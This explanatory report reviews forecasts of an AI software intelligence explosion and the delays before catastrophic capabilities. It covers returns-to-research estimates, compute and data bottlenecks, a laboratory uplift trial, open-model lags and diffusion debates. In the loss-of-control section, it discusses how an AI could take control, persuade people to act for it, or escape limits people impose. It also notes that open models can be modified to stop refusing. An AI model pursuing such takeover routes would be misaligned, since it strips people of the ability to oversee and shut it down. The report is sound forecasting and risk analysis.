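Fields from farming to computer chips have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. To find out how strong this effect is in AI, Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* from past progress in three areas of AI research (*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Epoch AI, 2025). They measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each area. Their central estimates of *r* ran from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three areas the 90 per cent range included values below 1.

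Chan and colleagues used these results to calculate how fast an explosion might be. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so ε is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before, and the pace increases tenfold after 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency, the 8.5 doublings take about 17 months in total. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The result holds only if *r* stays at its historical level and nothing else limits progress.

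The average of 1.40 for λ is surprising, because in the standard equation, as Ord presents it, λ is at most 1, since people working at the same time get in one another's way. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. With the same *r* but λ reduced to 1, ε falls to 0.28 and reaching the tenfold pace takes 23 months instead of 17. The difference isn't huge, but it is enough that a published value of *r* doesn't determine the speed by itself.

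The calculation also becomes much less believable soon after the tenfold point. In the first 17 months, software improves as much as it would in 3.2 years at the starting pace. Two months later, the total improvement reaches ten years' worth, but by then software is doubling every two or three hours. The model is therefore more useful to a forecaster who thinks AI would become dangerous after about three years of ordinary progress than to one who thinks it would take ten.

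Because of several problems with the data, the true *r* could be higher or lower than estimated. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power was growing rapidly during the period the estimates cover. Some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill credited to research may have come from this growth, in which case *r* would be lower with a fixed number of chips. But most estimates cover only the first stage of training and leave out later improvements, such as better tools for AI agents, so *r* could also be higher.

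*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with earlier ones, including one from computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues and one from computer vision in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). The last column below shows the result of applying the formula for a tenfold pace to each central estimate, with β set to 1 and software efficiency initially tripling each year.

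| Estimate | Area | Central *r* | Range | Time to a tenfold pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Never |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 12 years |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 4.1 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 3.2 years |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 11 months |

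Only the language-model range lies entirely above 1. It deserves extra weight because it covers the most relevant area, but it is one estimate by one pair of researchers. Ho and Whitfill themselves warned that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and called for experiments. The paper by Chan and colleagues adds little independent evidence about *r*, since it relies on Ho and Whitfill's figures and Tom Davidson is one of its 22 authors.

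### More researchers or better ones

The basic equation counts one AI with double the productivity as equal to two ordinary ones. Tadepalli objects that, by the same logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform.

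An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

Tadepalli divides the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and staff numbers about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people, which gives a figure of 3.45. Both figures have to be above 1, and the one for efficiency is only just high enough.

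Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, and 49 per cent of the runs produced an explosion. Tadepalli stresses that this share depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency was the lower of the two figures in 80 per cent of runs. No run in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did. Forecasters would therefore learn more from better measurements of efficiency than of anything else in the model.

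Other researchers think efficiency figures understate what the loop could do. Ord calls a model based on efficiency more of a "labour explosion" than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also choose to make their successors more intelligent.

Kokotajlo and Lifland make a similar argument about how to measure progress. Most estimates of *r* measure how much less computing power a new algorithm needs to match an old result. They would also measure how much more an old algorithm would need to match a new result, though no amount might be enough. They write that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best programs. Partly for this reason, they put *r* at about 4, while Davidson estimated 1.2.

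They are probably right that efficiency data leave something out, but nobody has good data on how much. They based their figure of 4 on guesses about how long human researchers would need to reach certain milestones.

### How far the loop could go

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy covers the years before full automation as well. It measures progress in effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Davidson guessed that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20 per cent of them, but he thought anything from 10 to 100 million times as much was plausible.

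In his first calculation, which left out any help from AI, human investment increased effective compute about threefold a year and closed the 10,000-fold gap in about eight years. A more careful treatment of investment raised this to 12 years, and adding the research done by partly capable AI cut it to five. The median fell to about three years when he varied the inputs and allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work.

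He gave a rougher argument for expecting the step from full automation to superintelligence to take less than a year. Software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and he expected AI to increase the research effort on software more than tenfold. If progress rose in proportion to effort, efficiency would double ten times in a year, which is a thousandfold gain. The argument depends on the assumption that a gain of this size would be enough for superintelligence.

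Davidson and Houlden studied this later period in more detail. Their model begins when AI has fully automated AI research and holds the number of chips constant. It has four main inputs:

- how much AI researchers speed up software progress at the start;
- the returns to research effort, *r*;
- how much progress suffers when many researchers work in parallel;
- how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

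The last input limits how good software can get, and returns diminish as software approaches that limit. Forethought, the research group that published the paper, summarises the result as about a 60 per cent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. A year of progress here means AI's total gain in a recent year from both better software and more computing power.

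Davidson and Houlden quote an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt of what a millionfold gain in efficiency might mean. A company that starts with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would end with 30 million far more capable ones thinking 120 times as fast.

They describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. The limit of software is the weakest input, because it rests mainly on interviews in which people guessed how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. Replying to a commenter, one of the two agreed that the true uncertainty about the limit was much larger than in the model, and that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely. A longer run of progress is more likely to reach the limit, so the 20 per cent figure is less reliable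 than the 60 per cent one.

### Dividing research years by a speed-up

In the forecast behind AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how long people would take to get from one milestone to the other in each pair without AI's help and with a fixed number of chips. They then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work, so the forecast doesn't require a measured value of *r*.

The gap between a superhuman AI researcher and a superintelligent one shows how this works. They estimated that people alone would need 19 years. The first AI would make research 25 times as fast as people alone could, and the second 250 times. At a constant 25 times, the work would take nine months, and at a constant 250 times, four weeks. The true speed-up would rise from one value to the other. If it grows by the same factor with each additional year's worth of research, then:

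time = (19 ÷ 25) × (1 − 25/250) ÷ ln(250/25) ≈ 0.30 years

This is about three and a half months and matches the 0.3-year median in their simulation. Their 80 per cent range runs from two weeks to 56 years. They also asked three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who gave a combined estimate of one year for the same gap.

The 19 years also come from a calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that about ten years' worth of human research would produce an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and that five more would produce one as good as its best. The total research effort therefore rises by half, from 10 years to 15. They define the superintelligent researcher as twice as far above the best person as the best is above the median, so the effort has to rise by half twice more:

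15 × 1.5² − 15 = 18.75 years

If the second step took ten years instead of five, the same method would give 60 years instead of 19, and the gap would more than triple, from three and a half months to 11. Both the five-year and ten-year figures are guesses.

The speed-ups have a similarly thin basis. Kokotajlo and Lifland arrived at the figure of 25 by combining small surveys with their own adjustments. To get from 25 to 250, they asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. A separate calculation gave 417, which they set aside because it felt too high. Writing down each guess is useful because a reader who disagrees can change it and recalculate. But the wide range is a better summary of what they knew than the median.

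### Research taste

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this method with the *AI Futures Model*, a single simulation that runs from the present to superintelligence. It has three stages. In the first, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. In the second, it acquires research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI does all the research and improves itself.

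The older takeoff forecast assumed a fixed amount of computing power for training. The new model lets that amount grow and counts the chips for experiments separately from research labour. Once coding is fast and cheap, the company runs short of chips for its experiments, so further improvements in coding help less and less. Choosing better experiments then becomes the main way to speed up research.

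The model's closest equivalent to *r* being above 1 is that improvements in research taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. With Lifland's median inputs, each doubling from taste alone would take 20 per cent longer than the one before, though growing computing power would still push progress forward. Taste alone makes successive doublings come faster in 38 per cent of the simulations, and in 17 per cent the effect is at least as strong as in the AI 2027 forecast, where each doubling took about 70 per cent as long as the one before.

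The change comes mainly from a new way of estimating how quickly AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments, would improve. The older model based this estimate on guesses about how long people would take to reach the next milestone. For the new model, the AI Futures Project looked at how quickly AI had moved from weak to strong human performance on various other measures. That is better evidence than a guess, though AI may not improve at choosing experiments as fast as it did at other skills.

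The model leaves out some things that could speed up takeoff, including AI that designs chips, builds them or automates the wider economy. It also assumes that computing power is the bottleneck in research, and Kokotajlo wanted to look more closely at steps that take a fixed amount of time. He trusted the model less for takeoff speed than for the date of the first milestone. He also thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any single input, which is a good reason not to rely on one model.

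### Computing power for experiments

However many AI researchers a company runs, it also needs chips to test their ideas. Economists describe the combined effect of labour, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *K*, with a formula such as:

pace = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Both inputs start at 1. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, a shortage of either limits the pace of research. If ρ is −0.2 and labour becomes unlimited, the first term falls to zero and the pace can rise to at most 2⁵, or 32, times its starting value. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a limit of about 30 times for the same ρ, even with unlimited superintelligent AI.

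The limit is about 1,000 times the starting pace when ρ is −0.1, but only four times when ρ is −0.5. A forecaster who expects a tenfold acceleration must therefore believe that ρ is above about −0.3, unless they also expect computing power for experiments to grow. Epoch AI, in a passage Forethought quotes, said it knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs depend on each other.

Better software may not solve the problem. It would let a company run more experiments on the same chips, but the company would also use it to train larger or more capable models, and experiments may have to grow with them. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, whose limited data suggest that a software explosion isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow.

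The evidence on whether experiments have to grow is mixed. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do this. However, some improvements, such as the transformer, bring much larger gains in big models than in small ones. The 17-month estimate and Tadepalli's calculation both leave out the computing power needed for experiments, and this omission is probably the strongest reason to doubt the 17-month estimate.

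### Data

Training has depended heavily on text from the internet and on examples from human experts. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. People may also be unable to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are.

Developers have partly avoided the problem in mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own attempts. AI research suits this approach quite well, because an AI can change a training method, run it and see whether the result improves. Biology suits it less, because laboratory experiments are slow. An AI that learns only from tests inside a data centre might also get better at those tests without improving as much at tasks in the outside world.

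If that happened, AI could become superhuman at AI research well before it became much better at laboratory biology, so a forecaster should not apply the same acceleration to every danger.

### Tasks that resist automation

Any part of the research that can't go faster limits how much AI can speed up the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. For example, if collecting human data takes 10 per cent of researchers' time and can't go faster, AI can make the research at most ten times as fast.

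Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the law assumes researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. An AI that picked experiments three times as informative would triple progress even if each one took as long as before. They also expect AI to generate much of the data that people now provide. Their reply is convincing for wasteful experiments, which better judgement can replace, but less convincing for a task that every project needs, such as a long safety test, because choosing better projects doesn't remove it.

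Theory also gives some support to the view that stubborn tasks wouldn't stop an explosion. Chan and colleagues cite a July 2026 paper in which Davidson and three economists showed that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce one. The number of tasks left for people would have to shrink quickly enough, and Tadepalli sets the same condition for capability. But Tadepalli measured how long the research tasks in METR's tidy collection take. The real tasks that resist automation may be hard for reasons other than length, and no one has data on what those tasks will be.

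### Long training runs

Training a frontier model can take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't directly shorten that. In the 17-month calculation, the third doubling of software quality already takes less than three months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. If every doubling required a new three-month training run, nine doublings would take 29 months instead of 17. The pace would never exceed one doubling every three months, which is only 1.5 times the starting pace.

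That example is too pessimistic if one training run can include several doublings' worth of improvements. Developers can also keep improving a model after its main training run. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, add that more efficient algorithms could shorten training runs. A company that needs half as much computation to train an equally good model can finish in half the time on the same chips.

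However, if the company uses the efficiency gain to train a better model instead of an equally good one, the run may take as long as before. Companies would have to give up some capability in each generation to shorten the time between generations, and Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far they could take this trade-off. Ord thinks other forecasting models neglect the time between generations. This delay makes a tenfold acceleration in software harder to achieve, but a few large jumps three months apart could still produce a very dangerous AI within a year.

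### Whether the loop already sustains itself

The loop sustains itself if progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. Tom Cunningham and colleagues apply this test in *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026). According to Chan and colleagues, the paper found that the productivity gains from AI had not yet reached the necessary threshold, but that those from newer systems were probably approaching it. METR's later measurements at Anthropic don't settle whether the loop sustains itself, because the company's other inputs were growing too.

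A company could cross the threshold years before an explosion. If ε were 0.05 and software efficiency were tripling yearly, the loop would sustain itself but would take 16 years to become ten times as fast. A forecaster therefore also needs to know how far above the threshold the company is. Estimating that requires data on how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Much of this data exists only inside the companies, so Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report it in a standard form.

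## From a capable system to the power to cause a catastrophe

A software intelligence explosion could make an AI far more capable within months, but the AI would still be running in a data centre. An AI that can design a weapon doesn't give anyone catastrophic capability until somebody can also build and use it. That takes access, practical skill, materials, money and time in the physical world, and defences must also fail. These requirements vary so much between dangers that a forecaster should estimate a separate interval for each danger.

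| What it takes | Cyberattack | Biological attack | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | An AI without working safeguards | An AI without working safeguards | Systems that people have connected to the AI |
| Practical skill | The AI can supply most of it | Somebody has to do laboratory work | Managing or persuading people, or running robots |
| Materials and money | Mostly computing power | A laboratory and its supplies | Chips, electricity and upkeep |
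| Physical time | Little or none | Probably most of the total | Depends on how much control people hand over |
| Defenders | Software companies and network operators | Suppliers, police and health services | Anyone who could shut the AI down |

### How much faster design helps

Suppose a dangerous project needs half a year of design and two years of physical work, so that people would need 2.5 years in all. If AI speeds up only the design:

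total time = (design time ÷ speed-up) + physical time

If design were ten times as fast, the total would be 0.05 + 2 = 2.05 years. Even instant design would leave two years, because Amdahl's law applies here as it does within AI research.

Better advice might shorten the two years of physical work. If half of that time goes on failed attempts, and better advice prevents half of the failures, the physical work falls to 1.5 years and the total to 1.55. Some of the work may also be finished before the milestone. A government that already runs a suitable laboratory has less left to do than a group that has to build one, so the interval depends on who is using the AI.

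A superhuman system might also find a route that needs less physical work. People may have ignored such a route because its design was too hard for them. Suppose it would take five years to design at human speed but only six months to build:

| Speed of design | Familiar route | New route |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.5 years | 5.5 years |
| 3 times human | 2.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 times human | 2.05 years | 1 year |
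| 100 times human | 2 years | 0.55 years |

The new route is slower at human speed but quicker above three times human speed, so the 2.05-year answer is right only if AI follows the plan that people would have followed. With tenfold faster design, a forecaster who gives the new route a one-in-five chance of existing should still put the median at about two years, but the 10th percentile at one year.

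Nobody has observed a superhuman system looking for such a route, so the evidence is indirect. One clue is how far people in a field can get by reasoning and simulation alone. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought expect AI to speed up research most in subjects such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. They base this prediction on how researchers work now, but it seems sound. If it is right, shortcuts are most likely where a simulation is accurate enough to replace an experiment.

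Two of their examples come from biology. Computational biology could help an attacker with design, whereas a defender who needs a new drug has to wait for human trials. Official schedules can add to the wait. During the COVID-19 pandemic, US regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after its final trial results were announced. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may have been partly because the law requires at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Physical and social delays can therefore slow the defence more than the attack.

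### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks involve the smallest share of physical steps. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents broke into real organisations during tests in 2026, without anyone taking a physical step. For dangers of this kind, a forecaster can set the physical term in the formula close to zero.

Defenders are harder to account for. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI on simulated company networks that contain known kinds of weakness. One of them, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that these networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. An AI that completes the exercise has shown that it can attack a poorly guarded network, but it may still fail against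 a security team that notices the attack early.

To cause mass death, an intrusion would probably have to disrupt something physical, such as a power grid. The number of deaths would then depend on how quickly engineers restored power and how long hospitals could manage without it. So even if serious intrusions come soon after an AI milestone, a cyberattack that kills thousands of people could come much later.

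### The laboratory trial

In biology, someone has to do careful work by hand. The best evidence on whether AI helps with it comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with safety training but no scientific instruction.

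The tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The main test was whether participants could complete the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Before the results were known, the team made assumptions about success rates, and specialists and experienced forecasters made predictions.

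| Completing the core sequence | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| The team's planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Specialists' and forecasters' prediction | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people finished with AI and five without it, so the trial shows no sign that AI helped. But this is weak evidence that AI didn't help, because with so few successes the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

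Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent range runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate was 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 in every 1,000 novices succeed at the sequence with the internet alone, as in the trial, about 87 would succeed with AI at the central estimate and 155 at the top of the range.

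AI helped participants make progress more than it helped them finish. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner, with fewer attempts. This supports the idea that AI can shorten physical work by preventing failures. But the models often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose DNA fragments and chemicals. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

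The trial tested only some of the steps needed to make a weapon. The team supplied the laboratory and all the materials, let participants do the tasks separately, and simplified some tasks, so success did not show that anyone could complete a whole project alone. But the participants were novices, and a trained biologist could more easily spot wrong answers and ask better questions. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how much AI would help a well-staffed weapons programme.

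The models in the trial are also old. The best one, GPT-5, became available to participants only on day 28. By April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about eight points ahead of it on Epoch AI's general capabilities index. Models have improved at practical visual reasoning too. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a test of questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which the top AI score had risen from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. That might make AI a better guide to work done by hand. However, the 2025 models scored very well on biology benchmarks, and novices still gained little from them. Only another trial in a real laboratory, with current models and more participants, could show how much the uplift has grown.

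### Loss of control

The physical share is hardest to estimate for loss of control, because it depends on what people let AI do. An AI that had to defeat an army would need weapons, factories and robots, but one that already ran much of a government's planning or wrote its weapons software might need none of these.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) says that AI adoption by three groups matters most in its scenario: AI companies, the government and the military. The US Defense Department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, and in one survey 51 per cent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. These figures show that the government and the military are adopting AI, but using it to draft a memo doesn't give it the power to command anything. A better measure would be how many consequential decisions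 an AI can carry out without a person's approval.

An AI could also get people to do physical work for it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, predicted in 2025 that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project replied that there was no reason to expect persuasion to be limited to the human level. If the AI Futures Project is right, a lack of robots would protect people less than it seems to.

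Forecasters should also decide whether the AI must be able to survive without people. An AI could take control fairly early while still depending on human workers to run power stations and repair chips. Doing without those workers would take longer, because somebody or something would first have to build machines that can replace them. The loss of control may be lasting even if the AI still needs the workers, so a forecaster who assumes the danger begins only once robot factories exist could place it years too late.

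How quickly people can think and decide also limits the defence. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration in technology to a century of normal progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Officials might have good AI advisers, but they would still have to understand the advice and agree on what to do.

### From one dangerous system to many

A second interval passes before a dangerous ability spreads from its first owner to everyone else. Companies such as OpenAI keep their best models closed, so people can use them only through services the company controls. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. If a leading company's AI becomes dangerous six months after the milestone and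 open models follow four months later, the time from the milestone to dangerous capability is six months for that company and ten months for many others.

The later date is the important one for dangers from criminals or small groups. A company can monitor a closed model, ban a user or withdraw the model. None of this works on copies of an open model that people run on their own computers, and users can often modify the model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

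The length of the lag depends on what the test measures:

| Test | Published | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch's general index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's short cybersecurity tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI's simulated networks | July 2026 | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch's cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

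AISI had measured a cybersecurity lag of six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025, so on its tests the lag has shrunk. Epoch used different tests, so its longer figure in October doesn't show that the lag has grown again. Applying either figure to biology would require separate evidence.

The lag could grow if the leading company speeds up its own research. Suppose it starts four months ahead and then makes a year's worth of normal progress in about five weeks, while open developers continue at the normal pace. The open developers would reach the company's new level almost 15 months after the company did. A large jump in a single model can have a similar effect. Epoch AI put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity, and AISI warned that its own results did not predict whether open models would match that jump. However,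 a thief who stole the leading model would remove the lag.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, but they may not be able to use all of it. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, who were therefore still exposed to flaws the developers had already repaired. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, so money is hardly an obstacle.

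### Whether diffusion takes decades

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI will change society much more slowly than these lags suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation for a World Bank conference, Narayanan asked how soon AI's transformative effects would unfold and answered, "Over decades." The argument doesn't assume that AI progress will slow down. After a company develops a capable model, it still has to build useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model doesn't remove the limits at the later stages. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious.

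They also distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a technology, from diffusion, which requires people to use it in ways that matter. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, notes that almost a year after OpenAI added its reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users were using them on any given day. Because they believe both benefits and risks come from deployment, they expect society to have many opportunities to intervene after an AI becomes capable.

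The AI Futures Project replied that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, however long the most cautious ones wait. AI companies face little regulation of their research and already use their latest models in it. The AI Futures Project also disputed the speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because mistakes on the road are dangerous. The AI Futures Project answered that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI that learned as efficiently from experience would not need decades. It conceded that industry would face more barriers, especially where firms needed robots or had to refit their factories.

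The two sides disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now. The AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. The questions differ, and the two figures could both be right if many doctors use AI for small matters but few rely on it for serious ones.

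For a forecast of catastrophe, the AI Futures Project is right that the fastest adopters matter most. Economic growth depends on what millions of firms do, but one group can carry out an attack without a regulator's approval or a retrained workforce. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that slow diffusion supports their view of the labour market, while their argument about misuse is about resilience, meaning defences spread across society so that no single failure is disastrous. "Decades" is therefore not their estimate of the time before AI could help someone cause mass death.

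Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for loss of control, because governments and companies can choose how much authority to give AI and how quickly. They believe that people can keep control of advanced AI without first solving how to give it the right values. The AI Futures Project agrees that methods of keeping control are valuable while AI is close to human level, but doubts that they would hold against something much more capable. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect self-improving AI to escape limits imposed from outside, though they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself.

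Slow diffusion can also make an attack easier, because defenders have to adopt new technology too. Suppose a closed model can break into an electricity company's network, and an open model can do the same six months later. If the company starts looking for better protection as soon as the closed model appears but takes two years to approve and install it, attackers have eighteen months to use the open model before the protection is in place.

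## Published estimates and how earlier ones turned out

Forecasters have published many dates for human-level AI but only a few estimates of how soon dangerous capabilities would follow. Those estimates start from different milestones and end at different dangers, and some predate the kind of AI they are now applied to.

### What the surveys found

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts to suppose that AI would at some point be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. How likely was it that AI greatly surpassing every human in most professions would exist within two years of that point, or within 30? The median answers were 10 per cent and 75 per cent, but the four groups of experts disagreed:

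| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

The overall figure of 75 per cent is higher than the median in three of the four groups, because people from the AGI conferences supplied 42 per cent of the replies. They had chosen to attend a conference about general AI, so they probably took the idea more seriously than most researchers did.

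The answers roughly fit a constant chance of success each year. If superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each two-year period, its chance of arriving within 30 years is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79 per cent. A 15 per cent chance per period gives 91 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance gives 54 per cent. These are close to the answers from the AGI conferences, the Greek association and the most-cited authors. On this pattern, the median wait is about 13 years for the whole sample and 27 for the most-cited authors. We would expect this pattern from people who thought that superintelligence needed an idea nobody had found yet.

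These figures are now mainly of historical interest. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to human-level AI, 48 per cent of respondents chose cognitive science and 40 per cent chose artificial neural networks, the technology behind all of today's leading models.

The research group AI Impacts later asked a similar question of researchers who had published at major machine-learning conferences. Its milestone was harder to reach, because machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The danger point was AI vastly better than people at all professions. The median estimate of the chance of getting from one to the other within two years was 10 per cent in both 2016 and 2022. For 30 years, it was 50 per cent in 2016 and 60 per cent in 2022. The two-year estimates may match partly because 10 per cent is a natural round number for something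 that people consider unlikely but can't rule out.

The forecasting website Metaculus has asked its users how long it will take to get from "weak" AGI to superintelligence. For this question, weak AGI means an AI that passes a short list of tests, including a video game and a school mathematics exam. AI could pass these tests well before it could fully automate AI research, so the users' estimates should be longer than estimates that start from full automation.

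### Estimates side by side

More recent estimates come from models and personal judgement. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, reports that the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model gave representative dates of May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The two dates are 38 months apart, compared with nine months between a superhuman coder and superintelligence in AI 2027.

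Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published new forecasts in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). Halstead adjusted the model's results for takeoff, the time from an automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. He set a maximum length because the model omits AI that designs and builds chips, and such AI would shorten a long takeoff. The maximum is equally likely to be two years, five years, ten years or unlimited, so at least a quarter of his simulated takeoffs end within two years and at least half within five. He also gave each takeoff a 25 per cent chance of having a minimum length of six months, because he thought the model might omit steps that have to happen one after another.

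In November, Lifland and colleagues published forecasts that imply a much shorter interval. All of them thought that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028. TED-AI is better than top experts at virtually everything, including AI research, so it can't arrive before SAR. Suppose one of them gave SAR a 70 per cent chance of arriving before 2028 and TED-AI 50 per cent. If SAR did arrive before 2028, there would be a 71 per cent chance (50 ÷ 70) that TED-AI did too. The 70 per cent is only an example, but any figure near it implies that the interval would usually last months.

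Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write AI 2027, estimated a different gap in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, June 2026). It runs from when AI could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs to when it actually does half of them. He gave a 25 per cent chance that this would take less than three years and a 50 per cent chance that it would take less than ten. He based this partly on the personal computer, which took about 20 years to spread to most of the jobs where it was invaluable.

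| Estimate | From | To | Interval | Method and conditions | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AI does most professions as well as a typical human | AI greatly surpasses everyone in most professions | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 | Survey medians, assuming AI reaches the milestone | History |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | AI does every task better and more cheaply | AI vastly better at all professions | 10% within 2 years, 50% within 30 | Survey medians, same assumption | History |
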